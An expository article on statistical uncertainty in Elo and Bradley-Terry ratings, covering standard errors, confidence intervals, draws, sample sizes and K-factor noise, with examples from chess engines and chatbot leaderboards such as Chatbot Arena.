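# Statistical uncertainty in Elo ratings and the ranking of AI systems from limited games

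## Elo ratings and why a few games leave them uncertain

An Elo rating is an estimate of playing strength based on wins, losses and draws. Chess federations use Elo ratings for their players, and programmers use them for chess engines. Since 2023, one of the most cited rankings of chatbots has used the same scale, with people's votes in place of games. Results depend partly on luck, which can have a large effect on a rating based on only a few of them.

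If System A wins six of ten games against System B, with no draws, its 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. With nothing else known about the systems, A is probably the stronger one, but ten games are weak evidence of that and even weaker evidence of the size of its lead. If the two systems were equal, A would still win six or more games 38% of the time. If A were 35 points weaker than B, it would do so about one time in four. A could also be much more than 70 points stronger. A system with a 240-point lead, which would be expected to score 80%, wins six or fewer of ten games about one time in eight.

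### The formula and the update rule

Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. At its core is a formula for the expected score, the average points per game that one side should take from the other, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If D is the rating difference, one side's rating minus the other's, that side's expected score is

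p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo himself used the bell curve of the normal distribution here. Most current versions use this logistic curve instead, as Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, explains. Some values:

| Rating difference | Expected score of the higher-rated side | Average result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 50.7 to 49.3 |
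| 20 | 52.9% | 52.9 to 47.1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 64.0 to 36.0 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 90.9 to 9.1 |

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but neighbours on a ranking usually differ by much less. Szczecinski notes that consecutive players in the top twenty of FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 rating points apart. With a gap that small, the better player should expect to score at most about 53 points from a hundred games.

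An expected score counts both wins and draws, so it is not the probability of winning. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg found that equally rated engines above 2,900 drew between 46% and 84% of their games, depending on their strength. An expected score of 50% between the strongest engines therefore comes mostly from draws.

Berg also checked how well the formula predicts real results. In about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or more, the player with the white pieces, who moves first, scored about 4 percentage points more than the formula predicts, which is worth some 35 rating points. In nearly 100,000 engine games, the advantage was about 5 percentage points, or 39 rating points. The remaining errors were mostly smaller. Human underdogs did a little better than the formula predicts, and engine underdogs did a little worse. The formula is a decent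 approximation as long as each side plays White equally often. Otherwise, the first-move advantage can exceed the rating gap between players ranked next to each other.

To keep ratings current, federations apply a second rule after a game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The multiplier K, called the K-factor, sets how many points a rating can move in one game. Suppose K is 32 and a system rated 1600 plays one rated 1500. The higher-rated system's expected score is 0.64. If it wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.64), or 11.5 points. If it draws, its rating falls by 4.5 points, and if it loses, by 20.5. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A win always leaves a player exactly K points higher than a loss would have, whatever the ratings. When two equally rated players play a decisive game, each rating moves by K/2, here 16 points.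 This opens a gap of 32 points between them, which is more than the gap between any two adjacent players in FIDE's top twenty.

A large K lets a rating adjust quickly when a player has really improved, but it also makes the rating swing with every lucky win. Berg reports that FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players rated above 2,400.

### Fitting all the games at once

A running rating, which is updated after every game, depends on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, with K at 32, and A wins six of ten games as before. If A's four losses come first, A finishes about 90 points ahead of B. If the six wins come first, A finishes about 6 points behind B, despite having won more games. Giving recent games more weight can make sense for a person, who may have lost the last four because they were tired or out of form, but the order of results between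 two fixed computer programs is meaningless.

The usual remedy uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor one unknown strength, θ, and puts the probability that i beats j at 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). A computer then searches for the strengths that make the full record of results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Multiplying each strength by the scale constant s = 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, converts it to Elo points, and the curve becomes the Elo formula given above. For A's six wins in ten games, the fit gives A a 70-point lead regardless of the order of the games.

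The fit also compares systems that have not played each other, through chains of opponents. If A wins six of ten games against B, and B wins six of ten against a third system, C, the fit puts A about 141 points above C and predicts that A would score 69% against C. That prediction is only as reliable as the two short matches behind it and the assumption that a single number can describe each system's strength.

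The two methods are closely related. Szczecinski shows that with the logistic curve, each Elo update is a small gradient-ascent step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings, based on a single game. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games to find those ratings. A running rating with a fixed K keeps taking steps as long as games are played.

Since only differences between ratings count, whoever publishes a fit has to choose where to put the zero. These choices vary, so a rating of 1100 on one list can't be compared with 1100 on another. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) centres its chatbot ratings on 1500. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which had ten language models play 22 social games such as Werewolf, sets the average at 1000. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets the weakest model's rating to 0 within a single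 release of its ranking.

### How a vote becomes a game

Chatbots do not ordinarily play each other, so a ranking needs something to count as a game. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the arrangement that most later projects copied. A visitor to the website types any question or request, and two unnamed models picked by the site answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation if the choice is not yet clear. The models' names appear after the vote. The site, now called Arena, still works this way, and according to its *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor casts it before the names appear.

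Each such comparison is called a battle. The preferred model scores 1 and the other 0, and a tie gives each half a point, as a draw does in chess. The rest of the arithmetic is also the same as in chess, but the expected score is now the share of votes one model should win from another, given the people who happen to visit the site and the questions they bring. Ties are common enough to matter. On SciArena, a similar site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, 1,746 of 20,832 votes were ties and 587 were "both bad" (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025).

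Elo can also rate players in games with more than two sides by treating each game as a set of pairwise results. In the free-for-all games of He and colleagues, several models play at once, and in each pair, the model with the higher final score wins.

### Why "Elo" scores for language models are mostly Bradley-Terry fits

The chatbot ranking first used Elo ratings updated after each vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) applied this method to the 4,700 votes from the site's first week and ranked nine models without margins of error. The sixth-place model, which had joined only towards the end of the week, was rated 951, 7 points above the seventh at 944. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 51% for the higher-rated model.

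By December 2023, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, had changed its method. Its update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that ratings from the classic rule had varied considerably. The group had looked for a K small enough to keep the list steady and large enough to let new models climb, and had settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and recalculating the ratings for each. This gave stable scores, but the group also used the spread across the shuffles as its margin of error, which came out too wide.

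LMSYS gave two reasons why a Bradley-Terry fit suits language models better. Chess federations need a rule that players around the world can apply game by game, but a website has the full record of votes. Also, unlike a person's ability, a model's should not change while its weights stay the same. The second reason is weaker for commercial models, because a company can change a model without changing its name. LMSYS had previously pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152. The newer version was not necessarily worse, since LMSYS noted that its visitors might have changed in the meantime and that the older version had never faced the newest opponents.

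Later projects reason similarly. He and colleagues add that with six games per pair of models in each of their two-player games, a running rating would not have time to settle. Plomecka and colleagues rank language models across ten games on Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, and contrast it with sites for human players. Lichess and Board Game Arena keep running ratings because people's skill changes and people choose when to play. Game Arena schedules the matches itself, between models with fixed weights, so it refits all the ratings periodically.

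Kargi and Salinas describe the usual practice for rankings built on human votes as fitting a Bradley-Terry model and still reporting the results as Elo scores. Readers can generally assume that a language model's "Elo" today comes from such a fit, which uses no K-factor.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

When Elo ratings are fitted to all the games at once, the order of the games no longer affects the ratings. Luck in the results still does, and one needs a measure of how large that effect could be.

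If A and B replayed their ten-game match a thousand times, with neither of them changing, A's score would vary. The standard error is the typical distance between A's score in one match and its long-run average. For two equal systems and no draws, it is about 1.6 wins in a ten-game match. A would win four, five or six games in about two matches in three, and nearly a quarter of matches would end 7–3 one way or the other.

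Statisticians can't replay a match a thousand times, so they estimate the standard error from the one set of results they have. For a plain average, they divide the standard deviation of the individual results by the square root of the number of results. NIST, the US standards institute, includes this formula among its methods for scoring language models on benchmarks. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

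A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value, but only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. For ratings, those assumptions normally include fixed strengths and games that do not influence one another. The 95% is not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a finished interval either contains the true value or does not.

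Suppose an engine plays ten games against an exact copy of itself, without draws. About one such match in fifty ends 9–1 or 10–0 for one side. From a 9–1 result, the usual calculation gives a 95% interval entirely on the winner's side of an even score. Anyone who knows that the engines are identical knows that this interval excludes the true difference, which is zero, so it would be a mistake to give the interval a 95% chance of being right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes this mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data, when the procedure has a 95% chance of success, with what one knows afterwards. To state a probability that A is stronger than B, a statistician must also assume, before any game is played, how large such differences tend to be.

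The interval also doesn't predict the result of the next match, because that match is subject to luck too. *On variation and uncertainty* cites a calculation that the average in a repeated study falls inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. In a ranking, two systems whose intervals overlap may still differ by more than luck would explain, and *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists assuming otherwise as a common misreading.

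## The error in a match of n games

The error in a rating difference estimated from a match of n games comes from the error in the average score. Chance moves that score up or down by a typical amount that one can calculate, and the slope of the Elo curve converts this amount into rating points.

### From the score to the rating difference

Suppose A and B play n games without draws, and A's expected score is p. Each game gives A one point with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p. The variance of a single result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). Variances of independent games add up, so the average score over n games has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the score:

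SE(score) = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For two equal systems and 100 games, it comes to 5 percentage points.

Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives D = s × ln(p / (1 − p)), where s is the scale constant, about 173.7. The slope of this curve is s / (p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 the slope is 695, so one percentage point of score is worth about 7 Elo points. Multiplying the standard error of the score by the slope gives

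SE(D) = s / √( n p(1 − p) )

This step, called the delta method, treats the curve near the observed score as a straight line. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024), which describes a chess-playing neural network called AlphaGateau, uses the same derivation for the difference between two players.

For equal opponents, p(1 − p) is 1/4 and the standard error is 2s/√n, or about 347/√n. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 681/√n:

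| Games, no draws | 95% margin on the score | Standard error of the rating difference | 95% margin on the rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 percentage points | 110 | ±215 |
| 100 | ±10 | 35 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 11 | ±22 |
| 10,000 | ±1 | 3.5 | ±7 |

The K-factor does not appear in the formula, because the calculation takes the whole match at once and updates nothing game by game. (A running rating has extra noise that depends on K.)

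The formula also extends to games against several opponents with known ratings. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark that rates language models by their chess games, adds up p(1 − p)/s² over all of a model's games and divides one by the square root of the sum to get the standard error. Each game therefore counts in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 against an equal and 0.0099 against an opponent the model should beat 99% of the time. It takes about 25 games against the weak opponent to measure the model's rating as precisely as one game against an equal.

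### What ten games can show

A's six wins in ten games give it an estimated lead of 70 Elo points, with a standard error of 112 and a 95% interval from −149 to +290. At the lower end of that interval, B is the better system and should score 70%, while at the upper end A should score 84%.

With so few games, the Elo curve bends noticeably within the margin of error, so a straight line approximates it only roughly. Meirelles (2002), in *ELO & statistics question*, advised a fellow chess programmer to calculate the interval for the score first and then convert both ends into Elo. The 6–4 result gives a score between 30% and 90%, which converts to a rating difference between −150 and +389. The upper side is longer because the Elo curve gets steeper as the score approaches 100%. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) also converts the two ends, starting from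 the numbers of wins, draws and losses.

The textbook 95% interval for a match score can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with ten trials and a true proportion of one half, the interval contains the true proportion 89.1% of the time. This figure doesn't rise steadily with more trials, mostly because the number of successes can only be a whole number. It is 95.1% for 17 trials, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40.

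Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in simulated tests of language models, where right and wrong answers take the place of wins and losses. They drew the models' true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions per test, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the intervals contained it less often.

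Both groups recommend an interval that the statistician E. B. Wilson proposed in 1927. The textbook method works out the size of luck from the observed score. Wilson's method goes through the possible true scores, works out the size of luck under each one, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the result. If A wins x of n games, the observed score is p̂ = x/n, and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

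(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )

The centre of this interval is close to the score A would have with two more wins and two more losses, so it is nearer to 50% than the observed score.

Brown and colleagues also recommend the Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. It starts from a prior, an assumption about how probable each value of p was before the match. The Jeffreys prior has about the same effect as half an extra win and half an extra loss. The four methods give these 95% intervals for ten-game matches:

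| Result | Estimated lead | From SE(D) | Textbook score interval, converted | Wilson, converted | Jeffreys, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 70 | −149 to +290 | −150 to +389 | −137 to +278 | −144 to +297 |
| 8–2 | 241 | −28 to +510 | +36 upwards | −7 to +488 | −2 to +535 |
| 10–0 | infinite | none | none | +166 upwards | +223 upwards |

For 6–4, the choice of method hardly matters except at the upper end, but for 8–2 it determines whether A counts as the stronger system. The textbook interval for 8–2 excludes zero, but its upper end corresponds to an impossible score of 105%, and two equal systems finish at 8–2 or further apart in 11% of matches. The other three intervals narrowly include zero.

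The interval from SE(D) has the opposite fault of being too long. Brown and colleagues found the same fault in its counterpart for proportions, although that counterpart covers the true value well when p is not close to 0 or 1. For two equal systems and ten games, the interval from SE(D) contains the true difference 97.9% of the time. The extra length is tolerable in such a simple formula and disappears as the number of games grows, but Wilson's interval is the better choice for a short match.

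### One-sided matches and clean sweeps

The margin is smallest between equals and widens as one side gets stronger:

| Expected score | Rating difference | 95% margin, 100 games | 95% margin, 1,000 games | Games that equal 100 even ones in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | ±68 | ±22 | 100 |
| 75% | 191 | ±79 | ±25 | 133 |
| 90% | 382 | ±113 | ±36 | 278 |
| 99% | 798 | ±342 | ±108 | 2,525 |

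The error in the Elo difference is larger in a one-sided match, even though the score varies less by chance. Over 100 games, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points at p = 0.5 and only 1 at p = 0.99. But the slope of the Elo curve rises faster than the standard error shrinks. Moving from 50 wins in 100 to 51 adds 7 Elo points, while moving from 98 to 99 adds 122.

Without draws, the standard error can also be written as s√(1/wins + 1/losses). After a 99–1 result, the term for the single loss is 99 times as large as the term for all the wins. The estimated size of the gap therefore depends almost entirely on that one game, which could easily have gone the other way.

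In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) matched the chess engine Stockfish against itself at three strength settings. The highest setting beat the middle one with 180 wins, 15 draws and 5 losses, a score of 93.8% and a lead of 470 Elo points. They converted the two ends of the 95% score interval to Elo, which gave an interval of 401 to 577. It extends 69 points below the estimate and 107 above, so a single "plus or minus" figure would be inaccurate.

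The middle setting then beat the lowest in all 200 games. The odds are therefore 200 to 0, which corresponds to an infinite rating difference. The textbook interval for the score is more misleading. With no losses, the observed variation is zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening on a 20-question test. Flick and colleagues list the rating difference as "not estimable".

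Wilson's interval still gives a lower limit, which for a sweep of n games simplifies to s × ln(n/3.84). A 10–0 win puts the winner at least 166 points ahead, and 200–0 at least 687. Doubling the number of games in a sweep raises the lower limit by 120 points. The interval has no upper limit, so even a very long sweep can't show how much stronger the winner is.

A prior produces a finite estimate, which is convenient for a ranking. The AlphaGateau paper uses the Jeffreys prior, which replaces the score x/n with (x + ½)/(n + 1). A 10–0 win then gives a lead of 529 points, and a 200–0 win gives 1,041. A prior that treats every value of p as equally probable uses (x + 1)/(n + 2) instead, and gives 417 and 921. The gap between the two estimates settles at 120 points as the sweep gets longer, because there are no losses to help decide between the two assumptions.

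Such a prior also distorts a whole list of ratings. When the AlphaGateau team compared its ratings with those of the established program BayesElo, the order was much the same, but the team's ratings covered a narrower range, with strong versions rated too low and weak ones too high. The team attributes this to the prior, which in effect credits the loser of every match with at least one draw. A very high rating built on sweeps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prior that produced it. Playing the winner against a stronger opponent solves this problem.

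### Draws

Between well-matched systems, the half point for a draw is close to the average result, so drawn games scatter less than decisive ones. If a share d of the games ends in draws, the variance of a single result falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − d/4, and the standard error becomes

SE(D) = s √( p(1 − p) − d/4 ) / ( √n × p(1 − p) )

For equal opponents, the standard error is 347 √(1 − d) / √n Elo points, where d is the fraction of games drawn and n is the number of games. With a third of the games drawn, the error is 18% smaller than without draws. With three quarters drawn, it is half as large. Ties on chatbot sites have less effect. On SciArena, for example, about 8% of the votes were ties, which reduces the error by 4%.

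Correcting for draws can determine whether a match between strong chess engines shows which is stronger. *Do You need more than 1000 games really?*, a discussion among engine programmers, includes a 1,000-game match between two versions of Stockfish that ended with 134 wins, 788 draws and 78 losses, a lead of 19 Elo points for the winner. The 95% interval runs from 10 to 29 points with the correction. Without it, the interval would run from −2 to +41, and one could not say which version was stronger.

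The 212 decisive games alone support the same conclusion. If the two versions were equal, each would win about 106 of them, with a standard deviation of 7. The winner won 134, which is almost four standard deviations above that. The 788 draws make the rating gap small. Without them, the results would correspond to a lead of 94 points.

Engine testers have a shortcut for all this. When Farina, in *Estimating ELO difference*, asked other programmers how large the error would be after 10 or 100 games, Kai Laskos gave this formula for two standard errors:

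695 √( 4p(1 − p) − d ) / √n

Another programmer, H. G. Muller, uses 560/√n, which assumes that one percentage point is worth 7 Elo points and that about a third of games are drawn. A third contributor objected that engines often draw two thirds of their games, and Muller replied that he had never seen so many draws. The objection is right for today's strongest engines. Berg found that they draw 46% to 84% of their games, which would reduce the 560 to between 510 and 280.

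In a close match, the shortcut agrees well with the full formula. Schröder's *Error margin* lists margins of 17 points for 1,000 games, 5 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000, roughly what the full formula gives when a third of the games are drawn. The same discussion includes a match of 7,999 games, with 2,879 wins, 2,452 draws and 2,668 losses. The lead is 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 15.5, and the full formula gives the same interval.

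The shortcut understates the error in one-sided matches. It keeps the slope of the Elo curve at 695, its value for an even score, when the true slope is s / (p(1 − p)). At a score of 90% in 100 games without draws, the shortcut puts two standard errors at 42 points, while the full formula gives 116. The shortcut's margin also shrinks as the score becomes more lopsided, when it should grow. Between 40% and 60%, it understates the margin by at most 4%.

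Muller's separate rule for extreme scores counts only the games that the stronger side failed to win. An engine that scores 3 out of 100 then has the error of a three-game match, 560/√3 or 323 points. The rare results do determine the error, but the rule overstates it. For three wins and 97 losses, the full formula gives 204 points.

### How many games a gap needs

Turning the formula round gives the number of games that a given gap requires. If the 95% margin is to be no larger than the gap D, two nearly equal systems have to play about (681/D)² decisive games:

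| True gap | Expected score | Decisive games for a margin equal to the gap | Decisive games for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 46 | 95 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 185 | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,640 | 9,470 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |

Halving the rating gap between two systems quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Over 2,500 games, a system that is 10 Elo points stronger finishes on average 36 game points above an even score, with a standard deviation of 25 from luck. Over 10,000 games, the average surplus is 144 and the standard deviation is 50. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of games, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. An advantage of 5 Elo points produces half the surplus per game, so it takes four times as many games for the surplus to reach the same number of standard deviations.

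The third column can make a gap look easier to detect than it is. When the margin equals the true gap, the measured lead falls below that gap in half of all matches, and the interval then includes zero. A tester who plays 185 games to find a 50-point gap will therefore miss it half the time. In the other half, the measured lead is above 50 points and exaggerates the gap by 20 points on average. An 80% chance of detection requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes about twice as many games.

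*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a more cautious calculation. It requires 356 games per pairing to find a 50-point difference, nearly twice the 185 in the table. The figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs more games because it holds for any independent results between 0 and 1 and does not rely on the bell curve.

The study repeated each pairing 10 to 18 times. Its precision came from combining 1,855 games from 28 pairings, with at least 100 games per model. The standard deviations of its ratings still ranged from 9 to 80 points, with a median of 40. At the median, the 95% margin is almost 80 points either way, so the study can separate strong models from weak ones but often not models ranked next to each other.

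Draws reduce these requirements. For nearly equal systems, the total number of games needed, including draws, is the figure in the table multiplied by 1 − d. If 79% of games are drawn, as in the Stockfish match, a margin of 10 points takes about 980 games instead of 4,640. Marcel Vanthoor, a programmer in the same discussion, thought more than 1,000 games useless for testing his own engine but allowed that gaps of 5 to 10 points might need them. He was right about small gaps, because even with that many draws, a 5-point gap is well inside the margin after 1,000 games.

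Few chatbot votes are ties, so the table applies to them almost unchanged. In the first chatbot ranking, the sixth and seventh models were 7 points apart. Reducing the margin of error to 7 points would take about 9,500 decisive battles between those two models alone, about twice the number of votes used for the whole ranking.

### What the formula assumes

All these figures assume independent games and fixed strengths. Independence fails completely when two engines with no randomness always start from the same position, because they play the same game every time. A thousand such games provide no more evidence than one. Flick and colleagues checked 1,800 games for this problem and found no two with the same first 20 half-moves. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* used a runs test, which checks whether wins and losses come in streaks more often than chance would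 produce.

More ordinary violations occur when one person casts many votes on a chatbot site, or when a tester stops a match as soon as a favourite is ahead. Engine testers also break independence on purpose by playing each opening twice with colours reversed, which can reduce the error.

If a company updates a model halfway through a match, the score is an average over two different systems, and the interval doesn't apply to either one. Alternating colours also makes the expected score vary from game to game, but with the first-move advantage that Berg measured for engines, this changes the variance by only about 1%.

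The standard error for one match also doesn't carry over to other opponents. In the Stockfish matches of Flick and colleagues, the middle setting was at least 687 points above the lowest by Wilson's limit, and the highest was about 470 above the middle, so the highest should be well over 1,000 points above the lowest. But when those two settings played 400 games, the highest lost 18 and came out 474 points ahead, with an interval from 417 to 555. Luck can't explain a discrepancy that large. No single set of ratings fits all three results, and more games would measure the mismatch more precisely but not remove it.

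## How the K-factor limits a running rating

The standard errors given so far apply to ratings fitted to a whole match at once. The error of a running rating shrinks over the early games, then levels off at a size that depends on K.

### Why the noise never averages out

Suppose A plays a long series of games, without draws, against an opponent whose rating is correct and never changes. A's true expected score is p, and A's rating is currently x points too high. If x is small, the Elo formula overestimates A's score by about x × p(1 − p)/s, because p(1 − p)/s is the slope of the expected-score curve. After a game in which A scores y, the update rule turns the error x into

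new x = (1 − a)x + K(y − p), where a = K p(1 − p)/s

The term (1 − a)x means that each game removes a fraction a of the existing error, on average. An overrated player scores less than the formula expects and so tends to lose points. The term K(y − p) is luck, and it adds new variance of K²p(1 − p) every time. The rating settles when luck adds as much variance as the correction removes. If V is the variance of the error at that point, then

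V = (1 − a)²V + K²p(1 − p)

The solution is V = sK/(2 − a). For K = 32 and equal opponents, a is only 0.046, so V is close to sK/2.

This result does not depend on the expected score p, because a one-sided series weakens the disturbance from luck and the correction in the same proportion. The expected score does affect how quickly the rating settles. The starting error falls to 37% of its original size after a settling time of 1/a games, which equals s/(K p(1 − p)), or 4s/K for equal opponents. After three settling times, 5% of the starting error is left.

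| K | Long-run standard deviation | Settling time, equal opponents | Settling time, expected score 90% | Even match with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 points | 174 games | 483 games | 347 games |
| 16 | 37 | 43 | 121 | 87 |
| 32 | 53 | 22 | 60 | 43 |
| 60 | 72 | 12 | 32 | 23 |

*Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments* (Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding formulas for a whole league, where the opponents' ratings also change. To first order, the variance of each rating is again sK/2.

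The noise persists because each update reduces the influence of every earlier result, multiplying it by 1 − a. With K at 32 and equal opponents, the latest 15 games carry half of the total weight, and a game played 100 games ago carries less than 1% of the weight of the latest one. The rating therefore mostly reflects the last few dozen games, even after 10,000 have been played.

### How many games a K-factor is worth

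The last column of the table compares this noise with the error of a fixed match. A match of n games has variance s²/(n p(1 − p)), and setting this equal to sK/2 gives n = 2s/(K p(1 − p)). For equal opponents, that is 8s/K, or twice the settling time. In the long run, a running rating with K = 32 is therefore about as precise as a match of 43 games, no matter how many games the player has played. A fit to 10,000 even games would have a standard error of 3.5 points, while a running rating based on the same games would have a standard error of 53 points.

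Draws make both ratings more precise by the same factor, so the equivalent number of games does not change. If half the games between equally strong players end in draws, the standard deviation for K = 32 falls from 53 to 37 points.

When both players have running ratings, the gap between them includes the noise in both ratings. The variance of the gap is about sK, so its standard deviation is about √(sK), or 75 points for K = 32. Two copies of the same program would be more than 75 points apart about a third of the time.

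Szczecinski turns this into a rule of thumb. If two running ratings differ by √(Ks), the higher-rated player has about an 84% chance of being the better one. That gap is 59 points for K = 20 and 102 for K = 60. (The paper prints 90 for K = 20, which doesn't follow from its formula.) For the K of 10 that FIDE uses for its strongest players, the gap is 42 points, more than twice the distance between neighbours in the top twenty. Frequent draws would lower it, but only to 29 points if half the games were drawn.

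An 84% probability is a fairly low standard, since it means picking the wrong player one time in six. With K = 20, the gap must be 115 points for a two-sided 95% interval to exclude zero. The rule also treats all true gaps as equally probable beforehand. Among players known to be close in strength, a 59-point gap is more likely to be luck than the rule implies.

### Checks by simulation and proof

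The derivation treats the Elo curve as a straight line, so it needs checking against the actual update rule. Szczecinski ran 200 simulations of 30 players with fixed strengths who met in random pairings. In one version K varied randomly among 10, 20 and 30, averaging 20, and in the other it was always 60. The formula sK/2 predicts variances of 1,740 for the average K of 20 and 5,220 for K = 60, while the simulated variances were about 1,762 and 5,807. The simulated standard deviations were therefore 42 rating points, as predicted, and 76 rating points, compared with a predicted 72. The formula slightly underestimates the variance for large K, partly because it leaves out the small term a. Two to three settling times are 69 to 104 games for K = 20 and 23 to 35 games for K = 60.

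Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved the general result without the straight-line approximation. If the players' strengths are fixed and the pairings are random, the ratings keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution converges exponentially fast from any starting point to a fixed one, called the stationary distribution. For small K, the average distance between the ratings and the true strengths is at most of order √K, consistent with the standard deviation √(sK/2). Halving the noise therefore requires cutting K to a quarter of its value, and the rating then needs four times as many games to settle.

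Cortez and Tossounian also proved that the stationary distribution covers every possible set of ratings, so any player's rating has some probability, usually tiny, of being arbitrarily far from its true value.

The average of a running rating is also slightly wrong, because the updates make each player's average predicted score exactly right and the Elo curve relating ratings to scores is not a straight line. In simulations by Cortez and Tossounian, the ratings exaggerated the gap between the stronger and the weaker player, but the effect was easy to see only because they set K to about 350 on the usual scale. Extending the derivation above by one term gives a bias of about K(2p − 1)/4 points against a fixed opponent. For K = 32 and an expected score of 90%, that is 6 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 53.

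### Good orderings and poor predictions

Whether this much noise matters depends on what the ratings are for. In *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, Robbins simulated a large field of players whose true strengths had a standard deviation of 200 points. Each player started at 1500 and played 250 games, and Robbins repeated the simulation 500 times for each K between 10 and 40. The correlation between ratings and true strengths passed 0.98 at K = 10 and levelled off slightly below 0.95 at K = 40. The noise formula predicts 0.99 and 0.96, respectively.

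These correlations are high largely because the competitors' strengths vary widely. In a field with a standard deviation of 50 points, the formula predicts a correlation of only 0.65 for K = 40 and 0.86 for K = 10. The top of a ranking is more like this narrower field because competitors there are close in strength.

Robbins found the win probabilities less satisfactory. For K of 20 or more, the average error stayed between 10% and 15% after many games. This measure is the error in the difference between the two sides' probabilities, which is twice the error in one side's win probability. For example, if A's true chance is 60% and the ratings imply 65%, the difference between the sides changes from 20 to 30 percentage points. The average error in one side's win probability is therefore roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. The noise formula gives similar values.

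Noisy ratings also make predictions too confident. Among pairs with a large gap between their running ratings, luck has usually contributed to the gap, so the favourite does worse than the Elo formula predicts. Szczecinski corrects for this by multiplying the scale in the prediction formula by a factor, without changing the update rule. The best factor in the simulated data was 1.13 for K = 20 and 1.45 for K = 60. With a factor of 1.45, a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 60% instead of 64%. The correction improved the forecasts for K = 60 but made no noticeable difference for K = 20. According to Szczecinski, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas had found a factor of about 1.25 in 2011 without connecting it to errors in the ratings.

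A best stretch below 1 means instead that the ratings are still too close together, because the players have not yet moved far enough from their common starting value. Szczecinski applied these methods to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

### Starting values and the order of games

A running rating depends heavily on its starting value until a few settling times have passed. Suppose a new model enters at 1500, has a true strength of 1700, and plays opponents as strong as itself. If K is 4, its rating after 100 games is still more than 110 points too low on average. If K is 32, the rating is only about 2 points too low on average, but its noise has a standard deviation of 53 points.

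Zanco and colleagues criticise the common claim in the sports literature that ratings converge on a team's true strength after about 30 matches. The number needed depends on K. After 30 games between evenly matched teams, about 25% of the starting error remains if K is 32, and about 65% if K is 10.

Accurate starting ratings can matter more than a season of results. Robbins simulated 17-game seasons, the length of the regular season in American professional football, with K = 20. When all 30 teams started with the same rating, the average rating error was still over 100 points at the end of the season. When the starting ratings had errors with a standard deviation of only 50 points, the games brought little improvement, because the long-run noise for K = 20 is itself 42 points.

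The order of the games matters even once the starting value has little effect. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Elo Uncovered*. They generated 1,000 results between two imaginary models, reshuffled them into different orders, and recalculated the ratings for each order from a start of 1400. They tried win probabilities from 51% upwards and K-factors from 1 to 64.

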